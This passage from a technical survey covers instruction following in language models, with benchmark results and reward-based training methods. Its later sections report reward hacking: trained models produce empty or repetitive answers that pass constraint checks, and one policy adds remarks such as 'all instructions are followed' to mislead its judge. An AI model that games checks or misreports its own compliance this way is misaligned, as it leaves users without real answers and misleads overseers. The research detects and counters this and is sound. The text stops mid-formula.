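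The strongest models score close to perfect on structured tasks, even with dozens of constraints in one document. None of the 17 models tested scored above 0.85 on flat tasks, where the open-weight model Kimi K3 did best.

Goldstein and colleagues also measured whether constraints in one part of a document interfere with those in another. They compared sections with the same number of constraints as the rest of the document gained more. Over the three steps from lowest to highest density, a section's score fell by an average per step of 0.4 points out of 100 for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5 for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5 nano. Strong models can therefore treat a long document almost as separate small tasks, while weaker ones can't.

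The leading models rarely failed on the outline, the number of emoji or the required content. They differed most on tables, lists, code and capital letters. Kimi K3 scored 0.98 on code samples, while three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

It is not obvious why flat tasks are so much harder. Goldstein and colleagues rule out the number of constraints as the cause, because all but one model still did significantly worse on flat tasks when they compared only tasks with ten or fewer constraints. The outline's 10% share of the score accounts for only about 3 points of GPT-5.5's 25-point gap. Mistakes by the judge are also an unlikely cause. When the researchers showed the judge whole documents in a separate check, it accepted 292 of 305 answers, while people had accepted only 227, so it is more likely to inflate flat scores than to lower them.

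A more plausible reason is that a longer text gives the model more chances to break a constraint that applies to the whole document. One of the benchmark's examples requires using the word "cards" three to six times, which is easy in a paragraph, but an entire article about a painting of card players could easily go over the limit. Whatever the cause, general ability does not reliably overcome the problem, since GPT-5 nano's average on flat tasks was the same as GPT-5.5's.

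### Long conversations

In a conversation, the model has to keep following earlier instructions as new ones arrive. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated user who adds, changes and drops constraints, moves on to new topics and returns to old ones. Its benchmark, EvolIF, has 12 groups of constraints. Code checks nine of them, and a judge model checks the other three. A conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row. The table gives averages over 150 conversations.

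| Model | Length in turns | Fully correct turns | Constraints met (%) | Turns fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 86.2 | 69.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 78.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 64.4 | 48.2 |

GPT-5's longest run of fully correct turns averaged 8.8. After a failed turn, it got the next one fully right only 29% of the time, and no other model did better. Jia and colleagues see this as a general inability to recover from mistakes, but the rule for ending a conversation lowers the figure. Suppose a model makes one mistake, corrects it at once, and much later fails the three turns that end the conversation. Its recovery rate is 1 in 3, because the first two of the final failures also count as missed chances to recover. The same rule also lowers the "robustness" score, the average share of fully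 correct turns in a conversation. GPT-5 scored 66.4%, but a 19-turn conversation that ends with three failures can score at most 84%.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) avoided this problem by giving every conversation 50 turns. It took constraints, such as a ban on pronouns, from real conversations and tested 11 models, all but one open-weight. With a single constraint from the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when the user introduced the three one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the two three-constraint drops were 25% and 40%.

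The 63% partly reflects the number of constraints, which rose from one at the beginning to three at the end. But models also did worse with three constraints introduced gradually than with three given at the start, so gradual introduction itself seems to do harm. When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. The length of the conversation therefore matters less than how long ago the user gave the instruction.

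### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a model reads and edits files and runs commands over many steps. Its instructions come from the system prompt (the tool developer's standing orders), the user's request, project documents, and descriptions of the tools it can use. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 217 coding tasks with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks each. The checks cover how the agent works as well as what it produces. Three judge models marked each check from a record of everything the agent did.

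Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models, passed 86% of the checks on average but passed every check in only 28% of tasks. The other seven passed 80% to 84% of the checks and every check in 10% to 18% of tasks. These gaps would be larger if checks failed independently. A model with an 86% pass rate would then pass 33 checks in a row less than 1% of the time, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

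Faulty checks could account for some of the failed tasks. GPT-5.1 wrote the checks, and a human audit judged more than 95% of them sound. But even if only 3% are faulty, the average task contains one faulty check. The ranking of models is more trustworthy, because it hardly changed between judges.

The models did well on stored notes about the user and project, but worse on "skill" files, which explain how to do a particular kind of job. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on these files in 58% of cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12%. Most models, though not Claude Opus 4.5, did worse in longer sessions, possibly only because those sessions involve harder tasks.

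Many of the failures look like oversights. When Ding and colleagues told the models which checks they had failed and let them try again, the success rate on whole tasks rose from 21% to 38% for GLM-4.6 and from 38% to 46% for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Counting and planning

Multiplying many small chances of failure explains why so few answers meet every constraint, but not why each constraint fails more often when there are others. In Vasileva's data, the average pass rate for a single constraint in a prompt with k of them closely followed

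72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each extra constraint cut the pass rate by about 8% of its previous value. The decline was far from even, however. Constraints on structure, such as the number of sentences, lost their reliability twice as fast as constraints on vocabulary.

| Constraint | Pass rate alone (%) | Pass rate over all prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| Exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
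| Bulleted list | 99 | 67 |
| Required words | 98 | 80 |
| No digits | 99 | 83 |
| Forbidden word | 98 | 90 |

The constraints at the top of the table require the model to keep count as it writes, while those at the bottom mostly need one decision at a time. Bans may look slightly easier to follow than they are, because a refusal or a cut-off answer usually contains no forbidden word either. But Jia and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations, where models did best when they only had to include or exclude something and worst when they had to plan ahead and keep track of individual words and characters.

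Models usually understand the constraints they miss. In Vasileva's test, they often came close, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50. As Vasileva added more constraints, compliance tended to fall fastest for the constraints with the most near misses.

Vasileva prompted three models to plan before answering and found no consistent improvement over a matched control, which is evidence against lack of planning as the cause of missed constraints. Letting a model correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of constraints it could handle by one or two at most. Five attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as five independent attempts would have, because a model tends to fail the same prompt repeatedly. Weak counting is therefore the best-supported explanation for failures within a single answer, and planning prompts, corrections and repeated attempts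 do little to fix it.

### Conflicts between constraints

Trade-offs like the one between commas and sentence count in the council prompt do not appear to cause most failures. If they did, a model that met one constraint would be more likely to miss another, but Vasileva found a negative correlation in only one of 601 pairs of constraint types, and it was weak. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated. When two constraints did tend to fail together, it was usually because both depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences.

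This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the program that generated the prompts removed combinations of constraints it classified as incompatible, whereas people write their own prompts without this filter. With 12 constraints, the program rejected about 98% of combinations.

Kutomanov removed conflicts more completely by having each rule tell GPT-4o mini, an older small model, to replace one particular word with another in a meaningless text. Accuracy still fell as he added rules, even though no rule could interfere with any other. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only half as many rules at that accuracy.

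Instructions that come from several sources sometimes contradict each other outright. Ding and colleagues wrote 32 extra coding tasks, each with one pair of contradictory instructions. All eight models usually followed the system prompt or the user over the project's documents. When the user contradicted the system prompt, Gemini 3 Pro followed the user in 40% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 64%. A developer who switches models may therefore find that the new model ignores a different instruction.

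### Early and late instructions

A bias towards earlier instructions may explain some failures on long lists, but it can't explain failures on prompts of ordinary length. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that in lists of 150 to 200 required words, models missed words from the last third more often than from the first. Short lists showed almost no bias, and beyond 300 words it faded because models were missing words throughout the list. Vasileva found that with up to 12 constraints, a constraint's place in the list made hardly any difference.

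In conversations, the problem is nearly the reverse, and models lose track of the oldest instructions. Kutomanov describes a test, MMMT-IF, in which formatting instructions build up over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by 22 points. Canaverde and colleagues also saw models recover after a constraint was new again. Together, these results suggest that models in long conversations can often follow an instruction but fail to retrieve it. Developers can work around this by repeating the instructions that still apply.

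### Training data and rewards

Models may also be trained on too few prompts that combine several constraints. Kutomanov cites RECAST, which found no more than ten constraints per example in existing training sets and reports that models trained on prompts with many more became better at complex instructions. Goldstein and colleagues found that training a small model on their own tasks raised its LIFT-Bench score from 0.42 to 0.82 but barely changed its scores on other tests. Scarce data probably matters, but many models fail with just three constraints, well within the range of existing data.

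The way developers reward answers could also cause models to miss constraints. Suppose a model meets each of ten independent constraints half the time, and reinforcement learning rewards only answers that meet all ten. The model will earn a reward about once in 1,000 attempts, and an answer that misses one constraint will earn no more than one that misses them all. This is a good reason to expect slow learning, but there is little direct evidence that it causes the failures described here. Models can still learn from such rewards. Kutomanov cites AdvancedIF, whose developers raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points by rewarding it for meeting a whole list of criteria.

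### When reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering, which gives a model room to draft, count and revise, helped some models much more than others in the IFScale results. When 250 words were required, Claude Opus 4 included 81.5% of them with reasoning and 67.9% without. For Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning made a difference of three percentage points or less at every number of required words reported, and at 500 the model did worse with reasoning than without.

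Some models met more of the constraints but wrote worse reports. When o3 had to include 500 words, it wrote only about 1,500 tokens, or about three tokens for each required word. Its reports became less coherent as the number of required words grew, and Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that some did not meet their standard for a plausible business report.

Reasoning can also use up the tokens needed for the answer, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Arize test. At first, DeepSeek V4 Pro met every constraint less than half the time once a prompt had three constraints. With a larger output limit and no other help, it didn't fall below half until a prompt had five.

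## Training on rewards for individual constraints

After preference training, many developers add a stage that rewards the model for the constraints it meets. They attach one or more constraints to an ordinary request and write a verifier for each. The model writes several answers, the verifiers check them, and reinforcement learning makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The stage doesn't need people to write example answers or compare pairs of answers. When all the verifiers are code, it is called RLVR for instruction following, or IF-RLVR.

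### Comparing answers to one prompt

Most of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO does without PPO's value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the expected one. If G answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

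where std is the standard deviation. Training then uses the advantages as PPO does, with the same kind of clip.

Suppose the council prompt has a fifth constraint, that the summary must include the word "libraries". The reward is the fraction of constraints met, as in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), and the policy writes four summaries:

| Summary | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all five constraints | 1.0 | +1.41 |
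| Contains a comma | 0.8 | 0 |
| Contains a comma and has four sentences | 0.6 | −1.41 |
| Uses "budget" only once | 0.8 | 0 |

The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so a reward 0.2 above the mean gives an advantage of 0.2 / 0.141, or 1.41. (Some versions of GRPO use the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.22.) Training raises the probability of every token in the fully compliant summary and lowers the probability of every token in the summary with two mistakes. The other two summaries contribute nothing to the update.

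This assigns credit more finely than a preference label, which can rank a fluent summary higher even if it contains a forbidden comma. Here a comma removes a fifth of the reward however well the sentence reads, and two mistakes reduce the reward more than one does.

### Finding the words that earned the reward

The reward still doesn't show where in the answer a mistake occurs. The summary with two mistakes gets an advantage of −1.41 on every token, including both correct uses of "budget". The summary whose only fault is a comma gets an advantage of zero, so training on this group doesn't discourage that comma. Adding up the checks also obscures which constraint failed, since a comma and a missing "budget" both give a reward of 0.8.

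A variant called GDPO deals with the last problem by standardizing each constraint's reward separately and then adding the results. In the council group, the four advantages become +2.15, +0.15, −2.15 and −0.15, before a final rescaling. The summary missing "budget" now ranks slightly below the one with the comma, because fewer summaries in the group omitted that word than used a comma. But GDPO still spreads each advantage evenly over the whole answer.

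In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to direct each constraint's reward to the words that matter for it. They run a finished answer through the policy twice, once with the full prompt and once with one constraint deleted, and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. If they deleted a ban on commas, the probabilities would probably change a lot after "Libraries will close on Mondays" and very little at the start of the sentence. Positions where the probabilities change more receive a larger share of that constraint's advantage, while the average advantage over the answer stays the same.

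With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, this method scored 38.8% on IFBench, compared with 36.4% for GDPO and 35.7% for GRPO. Scores varied by one to two points between training runs, so the improvement is modest.

Some constraints are easier to locate in an answer than others. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) describes a similar comparison for an answer that had to end with a postscript. The signal for that constraint was strongest on the two tokens that opened the postscript. A word limit is harder to locate because it applies to the whole answer.

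### Choosing which constraints to practise

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench, is the most detailed study of what to train on. It took random requests from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data and attached up to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. Some of the new types train basic skills, such as copying a passage from the prompt. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and the policy generated 16 answers to each.

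According to the paper's tables, IF-RLVR raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had gone through preference training but not the final RLVR stage from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The finished Tülu 3, which included that stage, scored 82.4% and 28.9%. The paper's introduction gives the new IFBench score as 45.9%, but the tables list that as the score of a Qwen model.

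The improvement on IFBench was uneven. Scores for constraints on individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, and for constraints on sentences from 13.3% to 36.7%. Scores for constraints that involve counting, such as including an exact number of numerals, rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. Counting errors also seem to cause many of the failures in Vasileva's test, and training on other constraints evidently does little to reduce them.

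The researchers also found that training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval never combines more than three and IFBench never more than two. One possible reason is that with more constraints, the answers in a group are less likely to all get the same reward. When they do, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

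The range of numbers used in the constraints also mattered. For example, a model might be trained on "at most N sentences" with N from 20 to 40, then tested with N from 1 to 20. Training on a range separate from the test range, as in this example, gave the lowest IFEval scores. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

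The researchers left out one category of constraint at a time to test whether practice carries over to other kinds. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out constraints on capital letters or on formats barely affected the score, which stayed at about 90%. Adding more of IFEval's own constraint types to the training set raised the IFEval score but made less difference on IFBench. Training a model to handle unfamiliar constraints therefore requires a wide variety of types, and the gap between 92.2% and 44.6% suggests that 54 were not enough.

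IF-RLVR also works on base models, which have had no instruction tuning at all. The table gives scores after training.

| Starting model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, built on Llama 3.1 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, base | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 74.5 | 44.6 |

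In all three families, the base model ended up better than the instruction-tuned one on unfamiliar constraints and slightly worse on familiar ones. This doesn't show that instruction tuning gets in the way, because the base models used a template that encouraged them to reason before answering, and they could write up to 10,240 tokens, five times the usual limit in these experiments. The researchers attribute the improvement on unfamiliar constraints to the reasoning. The trained base models were poor assistants in other respects. The Qwen one solved only 15.3% of school mathematics problems, since it had no other post-training.

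The instruction-tuned Qwen model did best on IFBench when it was trained on a mixture of single prompts and conversations in which it had to rewrite an earlier answer. On ordinary IFBench prompts, it scored 54.8% after training on the mixture, 45.9% after training on single prompts alone, and 34.7% after training on conversations alone. The mixture also gave the best IFBench score in conversations.

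### What the model can already do

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes writes. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked whether instruction-tuned models write enough answers that meet the constraints. They sampled up to 64 answers to each IFEval prompt and counted a success if any answer met every constraint. Both models they tested scored more than 20% higher this way than with a single answer.

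The models could still have been far from reliable. A model that succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. In a typical GRPO group of 16 answers, the chance is 56%, so the model will often have a compliant answer to learn from, even on prompts it nearly always fails.

How often the model succeeds also affects how fast it learns. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, gives a formula for this. If a behaviour appears in a fraction f of the policy's answers, and its reward is g standard deviations above that of the alternatives, then under GRPO its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to

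g · f · (1 − f)

The product f(1 − f) is 0.25 when the behaviour appears in half the answers and 0.0475 when it appears in 5% of them, so the rarer behaviour initially spreads about five times more slowly. Reflection used a related formula, based on how much rewards vary within a group, to forecast gains across 318 training runs. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for forecasts based only on the best of many attempts. The slow spread of rare behaviours is one reason to keep some demonstrations. Reflection includes a small amount of instruction-tuning data for each behaviour that it later trains with rewards, so that the model already produces the behaviour when reward training starts.

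### Constraints that need a judge

A reward based only on code ignores every constraint that needs a reader's judgement, so Peng and colleagues combined code with a judge in a method called VerIF. To build the training data, they showed a language model existing instructions and answers and had it write constraints that each answer already met, which makes impossible combinations unlikely. A script added the length limits. The dataset has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need a judge.

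During training, code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges the other constraints. The code and the model each give a score of 1 if the answer meets all the constraints they check and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The researchers trained the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 this way, then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. CFBench, in the last column, covers a wider range of constraints than IFEval.

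| Source of the reward | IFEval (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 59 |
| Judge only, for constraints that code can't check | 76.2 | 73 |
| Judge only, for all constraints | 81.7 | 70 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 72 |

Code alone did worst and lowered the CFBench score, but most of the constraints in that version's prompts earned no reward. The full method also beat the final Tülu 3, which had gone through preference training on about 271,000 pairs and its own RLVR stage, and scored 79.7% on IFEval in the same tests. All the training data consisted of single prompts in English, yet the model's score on the third turn of multilingual conversations rose from 40.3% to 54.0%.

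The choice of judge made a large difference. With Qwen2.5-72B, which is larger than QwQ-32B but does not reason before answering, the IFEval score was only 76.9%. However, QwQ-32B used eight GPUs and about 80% of each training step's time, so Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of its verdicts. This judge needed only one GPU, and the policy trained with it reached 80.0%.

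### Who writes the rubric

A judge needs a rubric that lists what to look for in responses to ordinary requests. Developers have tried rubrics written by experts and rubrics written by language models.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) used both at Meta in *AdvancedIF*. Experts hired through the data company Surge AI wrote the AdvancedIF test's 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

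Writing rubrics by hand for all the training prompts was impractical, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand expert rubrics and had it write the rest. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model as the judge, first on experts' verdicts and explanations, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the experts. In one example from the judge's training data, about hikes in the Ozarks, the rubric has seven criteria, including whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes, orders them from shortest to longest, and replaces two trails from the previous answer. The judge's F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini.

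Training Llama 4 Maverick with these rubrics raised its AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest gain was on instructions in system prompts, from 42.4% to 51.5%. On MultiChallenge, an independent test of long conversations, the model improved from 37.4% to 40.3%, while its IFEval score stayed at about 90%. In early experiments, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers stopped this by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and other odd additions and one against cut-off answers.

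Surge AI later had experts write the training rubrics as well. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 training prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. Some criteria cover things the prompt never mentions. In an example from Surge AI, a restaurant manager asks for a staff schedule, and the schedule should not assign employees to prepare pork if their religion forbids it.

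The experts tested each criterion on the judge before using it. They edited an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then checked that the judge's verdict changed too. When a poem had to "avoid alliteration", the judge flagged "his heart", so they rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants. This testing was important because a policy in training will exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently.

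Mehta and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on about 900 of these prompts:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, criteria met on held-out prompts | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| AdvancedIF, prompts fully met | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| MultiChallenge, retaining earlier instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |

On held-out prompts, the small model almost matched a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size (73.9%) without this training. The gains on conversations are more surprising, because the training data contained no conversations. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt, the median in their data, takes the same skill as tracking those that arrive over many turns.

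These results come from a single training run by a company that sells expert-written data. Surge AI also helped build AdvancedIF, so it is not a fully independent test. MultiChallenge provides better evidence that the training carries over.

### Partial credit or all or nothing

Developers disagree about how to combine several checks into one reward. One option is an all-or-nothing reward, given only to answers that meet every constraint. With this reward, the compliant summary in the council group would get an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others would get −0.58.

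He and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing reward worked better than partial credit, even though the model earns it less often as the list of constraints grows. The model averaged 58.1% on AdvancedIF with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. They suggest that partial credit lets the model settle for meeting only some of the criteria and exposes it to more of the judge's mistakes. The test also favours the stricter reward, because it gives no partial credit either.

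Partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns, 64.4% against 56.4%, but on complex single prompts it lowered the model's score from 60.7% to 49.8%. The paper reports an average of 55.7% for a reward that combines the two methods, but that reward's three category scores average 52.8%.

Reflection also preferred all-or-nothing rewards for Beam, on prompts with about 22 criteria each. Mehta and colleagues used partial credit, and they may have had little choice. If their small model had an independent 57.9% chance of meeting each of 19 criteria, it would meet all of them about once in 30,000 attempts. With all-or-nothing rewards, every response in almost every group would score zero.

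*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports the view that the better reward depends on the model's starting point. In each experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on prompts that all had the same two IFBench constraints. Giving half the reward for satisfying only one constraint sometimes slowed learning. But for some pairs in which one constraint was much easier at the start, the model quickly learned both with this partial credit, even when all-or-nothing rewards failed.

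### Training recipes in 2026

Two detailed reports from late 2026 show how developers combine these methods. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a model from the 106-billion-parameter base version of GLM-4.5-Air. Instruction following was the fourth of eight stages, after reasoning and coding. For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, Reflection included instruction following in the training of the specialist for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

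Both companies used language models to write constraints and the Python functions that check them. Amazon started with a pool of single constraints written by people. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, combined and varied them to produce 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each. Amazon then removed any prompt that the policy passed in more than 80% of eight attempts, because the policy had little left to learn from it. It also removed prompts that Qwen3-235B failed four times in a row, because the constraints might conflict or the checking code might be wrong.

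Reflection attached its generated constraints to real users' requests and filtered out unreliable verifiers and prompts that were too easy. It put the constraint in the developer's message 70% of the time and in the user's message otherwise, so the model would learn to follow constraints in both. A judge also had to confirm that the answer addressed the request.

For conversations, Amazon had one model play a user who tries to make the assistant fail by adding requirements, changing earlier ones and introducing distractions, while several other models took turns as the assistant. The resulting 13,000 conversations averaged 6.1 turns, and the policy wrote only the final answer in each. Reflection built conversations around four skills: keeping to a standing instruction, applying a conditional instruction only when its condition holds, combining a lasting constraint with a one-off request,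 and replacing an old instruction with a new one.

Amazon measured the model immediately before and after this stage:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |

The stage took only 90 training steps of 256 prompts each, less than one pass through the data. It did little harm to other skills. The score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 67.9% to 71.1%, while the score on a mathematics competition fell from 87.6% to 86.4%. Reflection reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench for Beam, but that figure covers all of the specialist's reinforcement learning.

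Amazon's engineers also found that instruction-following training helped the model more after reasoning training than directly after instruction tuning, especially on AdvancedIF's complicated prompts. They think the model needs to reason about the constraints before it can satisfy them all.

They restricted each rubric to necessary criteria. When they added about ten criteria per prompt for desirable but optional content, the model wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many of them as possible. With only the necessary criteria, the average response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 during training, as the model learned that extra text could break a constraint.

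## When constraints are met but the request is not answered

An answer as empty as "Budget. Budget. Summary." would pass all four checks on the council prompt.

Even strong models sometimes meet a constraint without properly answering the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same IFBench request with and without a constraint. Without it, the model wrote a full explanation, which three judge models scored at an average of 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the answer had to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the constraint check but scored 2.00 for quality.

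### Frontier models and the OLMo 3 checkpoints

Yoon and colleagues measured constraint compliance and answer quality separately. IFBench's code checked the constraints, while judges who saw the request without the constraints rated how well each answer dealt with it from 1 to 10. All the frontier models in the comparison had high quality scores when they received the request alone and lower ones when constraints were added. The models that satisfied the most constraints tended to have the lowest quality scores and the largest drops. This affects published rankings because the testing firm Artificial Analysis and several developers report only the constraint score from IFBench.

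The models differ in size, data and much else, so comparing them can't establish what caused the pattern. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developer, Ai2, released checkpoints from before and after the RLVR stage. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs. In each, the RLVR checkpoint met more constraints than the DPO checkpoint it came from but gave worse answers to the requests. The RLVR stage also trained the models on other tasks, so it isn't certain that the constraint rewards were responsible.

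Ai2's training curves showed no such problem. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reward for constraints and two rewards for general quality all rose throughout the training of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The quality rewards probably came from ordinary chat prompts, in which case they would have missed a decline limited to prompts with constraints.

### How training favours empty answers

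Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR to isolate the cause, rewarding small models only for the share of constraints they met. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after its preference training. Averaged over the five settings, the share of IFBench prompts for which the models met every constraint rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Both changes were largest for constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the models at the start. Answers to those prompts also became much shorter.

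This is reward hacking, and a small example shows how GRPO produces it. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the council prompt: a full summary without commas, two full summaries with one comma each, and "Budget. Budget. Summary." Their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training reinforces the empty answer as much as the good one and discourages the two summaries with commas, even though they inform residents. The empty answer is also less likely to break a constraint, since every extra word is another chance to add a comma or a third "budget".

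*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* had reported the same trade-off in 2025. With the constraints removed from the prompts, GPT-4.1 rated Tülu 3's answers lower after IF-RLVR than before it. The model's score also fell from 33.5% to 21.3% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge to compare answers to ordinary requests without constraints. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes a similar result, in which a model trained only on verifiers scored 89.4% on IFEval but got worse on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult open-ended prompts.

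### Signs to watch in training

The reward keeps rising as the answers get worse, so answer length is a better warning sign. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training constraints released with IFBench, and tested it every ten steps on held-out prompts. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0 and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model's entire answer, "China", received the maximum score.

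A median can hide a split between good answers and empty ones, so Goldstein and colleagues also counted answers under 30 words that scored at least 0.8. These made up 28.5% of all answers at step 180 and 38% at step 390. Some short answers are fine, but the increase is worth investigating.

Measuring length alone does not detect repetition, which is another form of the problem. In an example from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer had to be at least 972 words long and include "interview" five times and four other keywords. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and did not attempt the calculation. Developers therefore need to track repetition too, for example by measuring what fraction of the word pairs in an answer are distinct.

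*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct test, using prompts called trip wires that invite a known shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as an example. A rule then detects whether the model has copied the example. These results never enter the reward, so training does not teach the model to avoid the trip wires while cheating elsewhere. When the reward came only from code, the model took a shortcut on up to 65.7% of the trip wires. One version with a high rate of shortcuts scored 90.0% on IFEval, so a high IFEval score is little evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

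### A bonus from a reward model

An obvious repair is to add a second reward for answering well. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* used Tülu 3's reward model for this. If V is the reward from the verifiers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraints gets no bonus, however good it is.

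With this reward, Tülu 3 scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2, nearly as high as before the training. But its IFBench score reached only 30%, compared with 25.5% before training and 44.6% with verifiers alone. The bonus preserved the quality of ordinary answers but eliminated about three quarters of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints. The IFEval score dropped less, to 86.1% from 92.2% with verifiers alone. Part of the difference may be because this run sampled half as many answers per prompt.

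The method also requires running a second 8-billion-parameter model during training, and it picks up any biases that model has. *QUBRIC* reports that with ordinary RLHF and a Skywork reward model, answers grew so quickly that they exceeded the tests' limits, even with a length penalty.

### A bonus for likely answers

Yoon and colleagues looked for a quality signal that needs no extra model. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y, Bayes' rule gives

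log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every answer. The first term on the right is high when the answer meets the constraints, and the verifiers stand in for it. The second is high when the answer is a likely response to the request on its own, and IF-RLVR leaves it out. The reference policy can estimate it as the average log-probability per token,

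ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with the constraints deleted from the prompt. "Budget. Budget. Summary." would get a very low value, because hardly anyone asked to summarise a report would write that.

Simply adding a reward for likelihood made matters worse. The model learned to repeat itself, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues therefore reward likelihood only within a range, in a method called CALIF. Before training, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The values of ℓ for these two answers, both computed from the request alone, become the lower limit ℓ₀ and the upper limit ℓ₁. If r is the share of constraints met, the reward is

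r, if ℓ(y) < ℓ₀

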